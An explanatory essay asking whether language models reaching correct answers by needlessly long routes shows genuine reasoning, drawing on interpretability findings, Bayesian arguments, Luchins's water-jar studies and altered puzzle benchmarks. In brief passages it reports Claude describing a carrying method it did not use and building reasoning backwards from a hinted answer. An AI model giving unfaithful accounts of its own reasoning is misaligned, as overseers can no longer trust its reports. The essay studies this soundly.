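# Does a correct answer by an unnecessarily roundabout route indicate genuine reasoning in language models?

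## What counts as a roundabout route and as genuine reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and the best models now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, often by a longer route than the problem needs. Some readers take the extra length as a sign that the model worked the answer out, because they expect a remembered answer to be more direct. Others think the model is recalling a solution that fits the problem badly, or that it just tends to write at length.

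Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early example of a model built to write out its working, gave a complete answer within 39 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then continued to 901 tokens, giving thirteen solutions in all, each containing the answer 5. It broke the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, solved a small equation, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic would change anything.

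The 39-token answer and the 901-token answer are both correct. Whether the longer one is better evidence that the model reasoned depends on how models come to produce such text and on what "roundabout" and "reasoning" mean.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, adding one of the likely ones, and repeating. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the dominant design, the transformer, as a neural network with a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token by drawing on the other tokens. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of words of websites, books and code, then train it further on example conversations and human-ranked responses to make it a usable assistant.

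In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt asked them to think step by step, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models this way.

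The usual method is reinforcement learning, which means trial and reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure for an experimental model called R1-Zero. The model writes sixteen attempts at each question. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward if it is correct, plus a second reward if the attempt keeps the trace and the answer between the required markers. Nothing scores the reasoning itself. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

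A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward, and A sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. If four of the sixteen attempts are correct and all sixteen follow the format, each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless digression in a correct attempt is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

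### Routes, detours, shortcuts and recall

A roundabout route is a valid path to a correct answer that includes steps a known shorter valid solution omits. A long solution that reaches the correct answer only because two errors cancel doesn't count, because it isn't valid. The shorter solution must be known, because calling a proof roundabout requires a shorter one to compare it with.

A detour is the part of a roundabout route that one can remove without losing the answer. In the case of 2 plus 3, the detour is everything after the first solution, 862 of the 901 tokens. Some roundabout routes have no detour. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions, and skipping any of them gives the wrong total, but the route is still roundabout because 100 × 101 / 2 gives 5,050 directly. Deleting steps can therefore reveal a detour, but showing that a route is roundabout requires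 comparing it with another solution.

That multiplication is a short but valid solution. A shortcut, in research on language models, is a way to reach the correct answer that bypasses the inference the problem calls for, so that nothing establishes the answer. Millière and Buckner discuss a simple case from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to identify "keys" as the subject. A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would get "The key to the cabinet" right only because "cabinet" is also singular, and it would fail on the plural.

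Recall means reproducing a solution, or the pattern of one, from the training data. A recalled proof can be complete and valid, and it can be long if the version in the training data was long. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. So recall could explain any particular answer, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

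### How much to ask of reasoning

From here on, genuine reasoning means computing intermediate results from the problem at hand, where the answer depends on those results and the results change correctly when the problem changes. An experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates this. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside the network they found activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and separate activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding California activity, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer depended on the intermediate result and changed correctly with it, even though the model's output was only one word.

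Many philosophers would require more of genuine reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian holds that to infer this, the person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Other philosophers reject this "Taking Condition". Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

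Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, also consider a less demanding account, on which inference needs only a formal rule built into the thinker's architecture. They still conclude that language models, if they think at all, merely associate one thought with another. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering whether the models understand. They argue that the models generate text from learned associations without grounding those associations in truth or meaning.

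However, a stricter standard doesn't necessarily count against long answers. The position paper *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* ties reasoning to the validity of the process. According to its companion page, *What is reasoning?*, a process is valid when it applies rules exactly, whichever rules the reasoner selects. By that standard, the thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 could be flawless reasoning with a poor choice of what to do next.

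Other definitions of reasoning are less demanding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning as generating intermediate steps together with a final answer. Quanta Magazine gives a somewhat fuller everyday definition, in which the steps must also follow logically from each other, so a valid written argument would qualify. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model that imitates thinking out loud, tests the paths it produces and revises them is doing a form of reasoning, though a brittle one and without understanding. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to this kind of usage, in which "reasoning" has come to describe the format of the output rather than a logical process.

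The definitions at both ends of this range settle the question before anyone has looked at an answer. If intermediate steps plus an answer are enough, then every long trace counts as reasoning, including all thirteen of QwQ's solutions. If language models can only associate, then no answer of any length could be a sign of inference. The definition in terms of intermediate results leaves the question open, and experimenters can test whether a model meets it by changing the problem, or by changing an activation as Anthropic did with Texas. However, a model could meet this definition without understanding anything, and many people take "reasoning" to include understanding.

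### Three places where a route can lie

The route that a reader sees may not be the only one. The final solution is the worked answer or proof that the model gives the reader, and the reasoning trace is the text the model writes before it. The internal computation that produces both is whatever happens in the network's activations (the numbers that pass through its layers), whether or not the text describes it.

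A detour can appear in one of these places without appearing in the others. QwQ's Roman numerals were in its working, so a product that displayed only the final result would have shown the user a plain 5.

The internal computation can differ from both texts. When Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found paths running in parallel. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. Someone used to adding on paper might well call the estimate a detour, but nothing in the printed "95" reveals it. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. (The researchers caution that their tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so there may be more to it than these paths.)

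A short trace can come from a long computation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two functions that compute the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The first computes each number from the earlier ones and writes it down before going on to the next. The second computes two numbers at a time, writes down only the second, and recomputes the missing ones whenever it needs them, so it leaves a record half as long but does more work. This is a thought experiment about what text can omit, but real traces also sometimes differ from the computation behind them. For example, when Claude's prompt included a hint about the answer, it worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

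Readers often see a tidied summary instead of the trace itself, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, insist on distinguishing the two. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI published only a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary is weak evidence for or against detours, because an editor can cut a digression or make a jumble look deliberate.

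### Unnecessary for whom

A person can skip steps that a model cannot. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it must produce the next token. Levy and colleagues compare it to someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add only one word to the board each time. This person would write down intermediate results that someone with a normal memory would keep in their head.

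*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without a reasoning trace, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. These theorems concern what some transformer could compute as problems get larger, not how many tokens a particular trained model needs for a particular sum.

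Measurements on real models partly fill that gap. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three fairly small models the same questions twice, once with up to 2,048 tokens for working and once with a cap too low for much working, 32 tokens on most tests. The models had not been trained to write long hidden traces, so the cap did keep them from working through the questions in writing.

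| Model and test | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, grade-school mathematics | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, grade-school mathematics | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% | 90.5% |

On the mathematics problems, which take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, most of the smaller Qwen model's success depended on writing out its working. Writing made no difference to the score on the science questions, but Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen those questions in training, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how much computation the questions require. Without room for working, the larger Qwen model solved many more of the mathematics problems than the smaller one did, so one model may need to write down a step that another can leave out.

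"Unnecessary" has at least two meanings, and the same line of text can be unnecessary in one sense but not the other. Under the definition of a roundabout route, a step is unnecessary if a known shorter solution does without it, whoever found that solution. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) looks instead at the model's own performance, and speaks of overthinking when extra tokens bring little or no gain. A model may need to spell out a multiplication that a mathematician could skip. Hindsight also affects the judgment, because a check that confirms a correct answer looks wasteful only once one knows that the answer was correct.

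Researchers disagree about what written steps do for a model, even when it needs them. In Quanta Magazine's essay, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that the steps help the model retrieve something close to what it saw in training, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that they improve results, although much of the text can be removed and need not reflect what happens inside the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

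## How much a detour can tell about the process behind it

Mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides asked ChatGPT-4 to solve a problem from Plato's *Meno*, which is to make a square with twice the area of a given one. In the dialogue, Socrates leads a boy to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. The passage is so well known that the researchers expected the chatbot to repeat it. ChatGPT used algebra instead, multiplying the side by √2. It offered the diagonal only after they told it they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer, though it answered their questions about Plato's text well. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, Stylianides concluded that a chatbot working only from memory would "almost certainly" have given the classical solution "straight away".

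Multiplying by √2 isn't a longer method than drawing a diagonal, so this answer isn't roundabout. But people who take detours as a sign of reasoning argue in the same way.

### The argument and its hidden premise

Authors cut false starts and unnecessary checks from a solution before they publish it, and a textbook usually prints the neatest proof its author knows. A model that reproduces a published solution should therefore produce something neat. If its solution is correct but clumsy, the model probably constructed it rather than reproduced it.

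This argument also assumes that recall rarely produces clumsy correct answers, which is far from obvious. Websites contain students' homework and forum posts as well as textbook proofs, so a model can recall a solution that was already clumsy when someone posted it. Many problems have several published solutions, and the one a reader considers standard may not be the one a model is most likely to reproduce. A model can also recall a solution to a different problem, which works here but takes more steps than necessary.

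Tony Phillips, a mathematician at Stony Brook, makes the second of these points about the Plato experiment in his American Mathematical Society column, *Tony's Take October 2025*. He suggests that ChatGPT presumably recalled the √2 answer from its training too, and that the diagonal was another memory that took some prompting. The researchers then asked for a rectangle of twice the area with the same proportions, and ChatGPT wrongly claimed that no geometrical solution was available, because the rectangle's own diagonal doesn't work. Marco thought the chance that this claim came from the chatbot's stored knowledge was "vanishingly small". Phillips attributes the claim to a failure of recall, in which the model found no geometrical solution in what it had learned.

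They do agree about one episode. After the researchers had taught ChatGPT a construction for rectangles, it used the same technique to double an equilateral triangle, and Phillips accepts this as knowledge the model generated during the conversation. What makes the episode convincing is that the researchers changed the problem and the method changed with it. Clumsiness has nothing to do with it. (Marco and Stylianides themselves warn against reading too much into their results, since they could not observe what happened inside the model.)

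### Putting numbers on the argument

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel set out a rule for this kind of comparison in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (2015). An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on one's beliefs:

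odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model found its answer either by search, trying approaches to this problem until one worked, or by recall. All the numbers in this section's calculations are invented, since nobody has measured these rates in general. Before seeing the answer, someone considers search and recall equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Search produces a correct answer with a detour in 30% of cases, and recall does so in 20%. Seeing such an answer therefore multiplies the odds of search by the likelihood ratio, 30/20 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of search rises from 50% to 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

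The detour is therefore only weak evidence of search. To raise the probability to 90%, search would have to produce correct detours nine times as often as recall, which would have to produce them in only about 3.3% of cases. Someone who finds a detour convincing is assuming that recall very rarely produces correct ones, and the detour itself gives no information about how often it does.

The starting odds that an answer came from search rather than memory also matter, and they depend on the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a fill-in-the-blank item whose answer is the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A person who had never met the term could not work it out from the question, so a correct answer almost has to come from memory, however many paragraphs of deliberation come before it. For a newly written problem with unusual numbers, the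 starting odds would favour search much more.

The likelihood ratio can also count against genuine reasoning, depending on what the detour contains. A familiar puzzle asks how to find the one slightly heavy coin among nine with two weighings on a balance. The solution is to weigh three coins against three others, which shows which group of three has the heavy coin, and then to weigh one coin of that group against another. Now suppose the puzzle adds that the heavy coin is painted red. A model that still splits the coins into threes is giving the published solution to the original puzzle. Every step is valid and it will find the right coin, but it could simply have picked the red one.

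If search produces a detour of this specific kind in 2% of cases and recall does so in 20%, the ratio is now 0.1, and the probability of search falls from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. (The 20% figure assumes that all of recall's correct detours are borrowed in this way, which is extreme. With 15%, the result would be about 12%.) In both calculations the model gives a correct answer by an unnecessarily long route, but this makes search a little more likely in the earlier one and recall much more likely here.

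Comparing two hypotheses can also mislead when there is a third. Suppose that someone considers search, recall and a habit of writing at length equally likely, and that these produce a detour in 30%, 20% and 90% of cases respectively. After a detour, the probability of search falls from 33% to 30/(30 + 20 + 90), or about 21%. Search is now 1.5 times as likely as recall, but both are less likely than before because the habit produces detours more often.

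### Why the kind of detour matters more than its length

Scholars who edit ancient texts usually have no original, only later manuscripts that differ from each other, and they have to work out the family tree that connects them. In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (edited by Roelli, 2020), Paolo Chiesa explains that they look for shared errors. Shared correct wording doesn't prove a special connection between two manuscripts, because any number of scribes may have copied that passage accurately. But if two manuscripts share a strange mistake, one scribe probably made it and later scribes copied it.

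The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has *omnia existentia*, "all existing things", which the context requires, but two others have *divina existentia*, "divine existing things". Two scribes are unlikely to have made this substitution independently, so if neither manuscript is a copy of the other, both probably derive from a lost manuscript that had the mistake.

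A shared error is useful evidence of a connection between manuscripts when scribes are unlikely to make it independently and unlikely to correct it. Chiesa notes that a scribe can easily skip a name in a list of similar names, so several scribes may do it independently. A plain grammatical slip is also a poor guide, because the next scribe may correct it and so remove the sign of a connection. Some scholars treat an error's usefulness as a matter of degree and give different variants different weights, according to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*.

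The same approach works for solutions. Two people who solve a problem independently will share the correct answer and many of the steps it needs, and they may share some needless steps too. QwQ checked 2 plus 3 by subtraction, as many schoolchildren learn to do, so finding that check in a published solution would be very weak evidence of where QwQ's check came from. The evidence would be stronger if a model's proof treated the case n = 17 separately for no reason and an older proof of a related theorem did the same. That detour might take up only one line, but it would be better evidence of where the proof came from than several hundred words of routine checking.

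Sober and Steel give a formula for how strongly a shared trait supports common ancestry. They were interested in Darwin's remark that useful traits are poor evidence of common ancestry, since whales and fish could each have acquired a streamlined body by adapting to water. Let p be the probability that a species has a certain trait. If two species share the trait, and any common ancestor lived very recently, the likelihood ratio for common ancestry over separate ancestry is about 1/p, so rarer traits are stronger evidence. For proofs, p is the probability that someone working independently would include the shared step. The ratio in favour of copying is about 2 if half of all independent solvers would include it, and about 100 if one in a hundred would.

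This assumes that copying preserves the step. For species that separated longer ago, Sober and Steel derive

likelihood ratio = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−2rt)

where t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. The last factor shrinks from 1 towards 0 as changes pile up. A model that rewords what it remembers has a similar effect. With p at one in a hundred and the last factor at 0.3, the ratio falls from 100 to about 31, which is still a great deal more than the 1.5 of the first calculation.

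Sober and Steel also show that Darwin's remark isn't right in every case. The genetic code does the same useful job in every organism, yet biologists regard its near-universality as strong evidence of common ancestry. A similarity is strong evidence of a common origin when it would be improbable without one, and uselessness is only a rough guide to that improbability. A needless step in a proof can be so common that one learns nothing from it, and an ingenious step can point to copying even if the proof needs it.

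Some publishers plant errors in their work to detect copying. Mapmakers have added invented streets and towns to their maps, and a telephone company called Rural added fictitious listings to its directory, which figured in the case that led to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Feist* (1991). Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious. Two compilers working independently would list many of the same real subscribers, but they would not invent the same four fictitious ones.

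A detail can be evidence of copying even when it is accurate. Ordnance Survey's *AA copyright breach settlement* explains how Britain's national mapping agency showed that the Automobile Association had copied its maps. The agency compared the two sets of maps and found its own distinctive styling in both. A detour is more like this styling than like a false detail, because its steps are valid. A reader checking whether a model copied a solution can look for arbitrary choices, such as an odd order of cases or a bound much weaker than the author could have proved, as well as mistakes.

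Finding no such detail is much weaker evidence. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the mapmakers' trick on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted made-up passages into books, had the model trained from scratch on the books, and tested whether they could tell the planted passages from similar ones it had never seen. Passages repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave a score of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model was small, and the tests measured how predictable a passage was to the model, not whether it would reproduce the passage, so the figures don't carry over to large models. But a model can evidently train on a text without showing any detectable sign of it.

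Matches can also occur by chance. Suppose an independent solver has a 1% chance of sharing some odd detail with any given published solution. If these chances are independent, someone who compares the answer with 200 solutions has an 87% chance of finding at least one match (1 − 0.99^200). The likelihood ratio should then use 87% rather than 1%. A match is more convincing if it involves several odd details from a single source, or if the reader named the source before looking.

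Even a clear match shows only where the route came from. A student who learned long division from a book copies the book's method but still has to compute each digit. Similarly, a model could follow a remembered proof while working out the intermediate results from the new problem, and that would be genuine reasoning in the sense used here. To find out whether it did, one has to change something and see what happens.

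### What five explanations predict

At least five processes could produce a correct answer with a detour. The model may have recalled a solution that was already long or that belongs to another problem. It may have searched for a solution. It may habitually write at length, adding explanations and checks whether or not they help. It may have settled on the answer early and written the working afterwards. Or the network may use a roundabout algorithm internally, like the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The table shows the results we would expect from five tests under each explanation.

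| Explanation | Change the numbers | Remove the difficulty | Sample many times | Alter a middle step | Compare with published solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Same route, sometimes with the old answer | The needless steps remain | Same route, with the same odd details | The remembered text or answer tends to return | Close match, odd details included |
| Search | Correct new answer, different dead ends | The route gets shorter | Routes and dead ends vary | The answer changes, or the model finds the error and repairs it | Familiar methods, few shared odd details |
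| Habit of length | Similar padding around the new answer | The length changes little | Similar length, varying content | No effect if the step is padding | Similar style, no particular source |
| Answer settled early | Correct only if the model can get the new answer without the text | The answer still comes first, whatever the length | Steady answer, varying justifications | The answer stays the same | No particular match |
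| Roundabout internal algorithm | Correct wherever the algorithm works | The internal detour may remain behind a short text | Same internal route behind different texts | Altering the text may do nothing; altering the right activation changes the answer | The text may match a textbook method that the network does not use |

These are tendencies, and each test has a weakness. Changing the numbers catches a model that has memorized an answer. Finding the heavy coin among 27 instead of nine takes three weighings instead of two, so a model that still answers "two" fails. But a model that remembers the general method will pass. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs this test with paraphrasing. A small edit that changes the meaning of a question should change a reasoner's answer, while a paraphrase should not. A model that relies on memory may keep the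 old answer after the edit and fail on the paraphrase. Using both tests helps distinguish a model that follows the problem from one whose answer changes with any rewording.

Removing the difficulty means changing the problem so that the long route no longer has a purpose, as with the red coin. This is a good test of whether a detour came from memory, and models often do badly on it. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but only 50.7% on riddle-like questions that needed just a literal answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models rarely adjusted their reasoning to slightly altered puzzles. However, a model that habitually writes long answers would also keep writing after the difficulty was removed, so one has to check whether the leftover steps belong to the old problem or are padding that would fit any problem.

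Sampling means asking the same question repeatedly while the model picks its words partly at random. If the model solves a problem afresh a hundred times, its arbitrary choices should vary, so a useless lemma that appears in every attempt looks memorized. A court reasoned similarly about a human author in *George T. Bisel Co. v. Welsh*, a 1904 case about two legal digests. It thought even the same author would be unlikely to make the same mistakes in two volumes, compiled years apart, if both were original work. Still, a model with strong preferences could repeat a choice without having copied it, and if the randomness is set low, the attempts will be nearly identical anyway.

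Altering a middle step tests whether the answer depends on the text. An experimenter might change "12 × 7 = 84" to "12 × 7 = 94" and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was using that line. If the answer stays correct, the model may have already determined it, memorized it, corrected the mistake, or never needed the line. It helps to use a problem with new numbers, so that the model can't have memorized the answer, and to check whether it openly corrects the mistake.

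Comparing the route with published solutions is the only one of the five tests that needs no further access to the model. But it requires knowing what the model was trained on, and Meeus and colleagues observe that developers have grown more reluctant to disclose this.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A habit of writing at length explains the extra text but not how the model found the answer, so it can accompany either recall or search. Recall and computation can also mix. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on tasks such as four-digit addition, with some deliberately wrong answers in the training data. The models memorized the wrong answers by building on the same mechanisms they used to add correctly, and those mechanisms kept working even when the models produced a memorized error. These models wrote out no steps and were far smaller than current ones, but the result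 is a reason not to expect every answer to fit just one row of the table.

Several tests together can give stronger evidence than a single detour. In the first calculation, a detour raised the probability of search to 60%. If the experimenter then changes the numbers in the problem, search might give a correct new answer in 90% of cases and recall in 30%. A correct answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of search. If the two observations are independent under each explanation, multiplying this by the detour's ratio of 1.5 gives 4.5, which raises the probability of search to about 82%. The changed numbers alone would have raised it to 75%.

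## Recalling a familiar solution that is longer than the problem needs

People also take needlessly long routes to correct answers. A psychologist can control what they practise beforehand, which outside researchers can't do with a commercial language model. The best-known experiments of this kind, which Abraham Luchins published in 1942, used puzzles about water jars.

### Luchins's water jars

In each puzzle, the solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a certain amount of water. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists a typical series. In an early problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100. The next four problems have the same solution, B − A − 2C.

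The next problem is to measure 20 quarts using jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is simpler. Most of Luchins's participants missed the simpler method. In one group of first-year college students, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems of this kind used the long method. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for an attitude or setting. Psychologists also call it a mental set, meaning a tendency to keep using a practised method when it is no longer efficient, or even when it no longer works.

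The series also contains a control problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The long method gives 42 here, while 28 − 3 gives 25, so anyone who solves the problem has dropped the practised method.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this on 81 students. Each student solved between 0 and 40 practice problems, then two problems that allow either method, then the control problem.

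| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems that allow either | Solved the control problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Of the 81 students, 79 correctly solved both problems that allow either method, so using the long method did not hurt accuracy. Practice accounts for most of the correct answers with unnecessary steps. The share of students who failed to use the short method on both problems was 24% without practice and 93% after 40 practice problems, a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.9. The groups were small, but on this task a detour is clearly evidence that someone is reusing a method. We would expect the opposite if clumsy answers had to be freshly worked out.

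Of the students given ten practice problems, none used the short method on both of the earlier problems, but all of them found it once the long method failed. Students given 40 practice problems answered the earlier problems in much the same way, but fewer than half solved the control problem. You couldn't tell from the long answers alone which students could still find the short method.

Children will even copy a step that they can see is useless. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both actions. When it was transparent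 and they could see that the top hole led nowhere, they mostly skipped the first action, while the children mostly kept it. The children still got the reward, so they had no practical reason to drop the extra step. They may have understood the box and copied the step anyway, since a child may sensibly assume that an adult has a reason for doing something.

### River crossings without the obstacle

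In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves those two alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage if he leaves it alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings, including one in which the farmer brings the goat back.

Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, changed the river-crossing puzzle by giving the farmer a boat with three secure compartments, so that one crossing is enough. GPT-4 Turbo proposed putting the wolf, the goat and the cabbage in separate compartments and crossing once. Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro all used the seven crossings of the original puzzle, and their plans still get everything across safely. Llama 3 70B's plan fails because it leaves the goat alone with the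 cabbage.

Claude 3 Opus even mentioned the compartments, but in its plan the farmer takes the goat "in one compartment" and leaves the other two passengers behind. Someone planning the trip from scratch would have no reason to carry one animal in a boat with room for three, let alone to bring the goat back. Such a strange step suggests that the plan came from a particular source.

Williams and Huckle gave all these seven-crossing answers a score of 0%. They asked how the farmer could cross "efficiently", so the marking is fair. Without that word, the three working plans would have been correct answers by a roundabout route. In a puzzle from 2025, four people with supplies, weighing 290 kg in all, want to cross in a boat that carries 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the total was within the limit but that they could not all go at once, and gave a plan with five crossings. The plan gets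 everyone across, but the puzzle was to find the minimum number of crossings, so "5" is wrong. A recalled solution that is too long can count as correct when the task is to find a way to do something, but it usually fails when the task is to find the fewest steps.

Sometimes a model adds a limit that is in the familiar puzzle but not in the question. Williams and Huckle asked for the best way to find the fastest of six horses, with no limit on how many can race together. Llama 3 70B's answer began with a limit of two horses per race. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer ruled out racing all six at once and proposed two heats of three, followed by a final among the top two from each. This method finds the fastest horse, but it takes three races instead of one.

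These examples show that recall can produce correct but roundabout answers, but not how often it does. Williams and Huckle kept a question only if at least one model failed it. They also tested models from early 2024, which are several generations old. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes similar behaviour on a puzzle about a farmer and two chickens. Some models used five crossings even though the boat could take all three at once.

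Later models have done better on such puzzles. In *LLM+AL* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved the basic river puzzle but failed a variant, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved both. *GIM* (2026) includes a more elaborate version. A person weighing 60 kg must take a wolf and a goat (10 kg each) and a cabbage and a dove (1 kg each) across a river on a raft that carries 70 kg. Holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The task is to find the fewest crossings, which is three. The person takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove (72 kg including the person, less 5 kg of lift), comes back alone, and fetches the goat.

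Four leading models of early 2026, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, scored an average of 0.796 out of 1 on this problem. A model that repeated the seven crossings would have given the wrong number, so these models evidently departed from the famous solution at least sometimes. But this is a single problem marked with partial credit, and the average doesn't show how many detours the models took. *The Riddle Riddle*, also from 2026, shows that the tendency hasn't disappeared.

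### How often the leftover steps do no harm

The best available count comes from Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, which is also the source of the 300 kg boat example. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one just enough to make the answer obvious. Four people then read the models' solutions, looking for wrong or superfluous material carried over from the original puzzle. The table gives the results for five of the eight models, converted from percentages to numbers of puzzles.

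| Model | Correct answers (of 97) | Correct, with material from the old puzzle | Wrong, with material from the old puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 12 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 4 | 37 |
| o1 | 58 | 6 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 4 | 30 |

Across all eight models, 447 solutions contained material from the old puzzle, and 54 of those, about one in eight, had the correct answer. So recall usually did harm on these puzzles. But the share of correct answers that contained recalled material varied widely, from 13 out of 19 for GPT-4o to 4 out of 61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correct answer from GPT-4o on this test therefore probably contains material from the famous version.

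These proportions don't carry over to ordinary questions. The puzzle writers were told to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try again if they did not. They also preferred changes that would make the old answer wrong, which makes recall easy to detect but produces errors in many cases that might otherwise have produced correct but roundabout answers. A test like this is therefore less likely to include puzzles where the recalled solution still works. On ordinary questions, harmless recall may be more common, relative to harmful recall, than one in eight.

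However, not all of the 54 correct solutions are valid. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The standard solution adds the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. No meeting changes this remainder. It starts at 1, and it would be 0 if all 45 chameleons had the same colour, so the answer is no.

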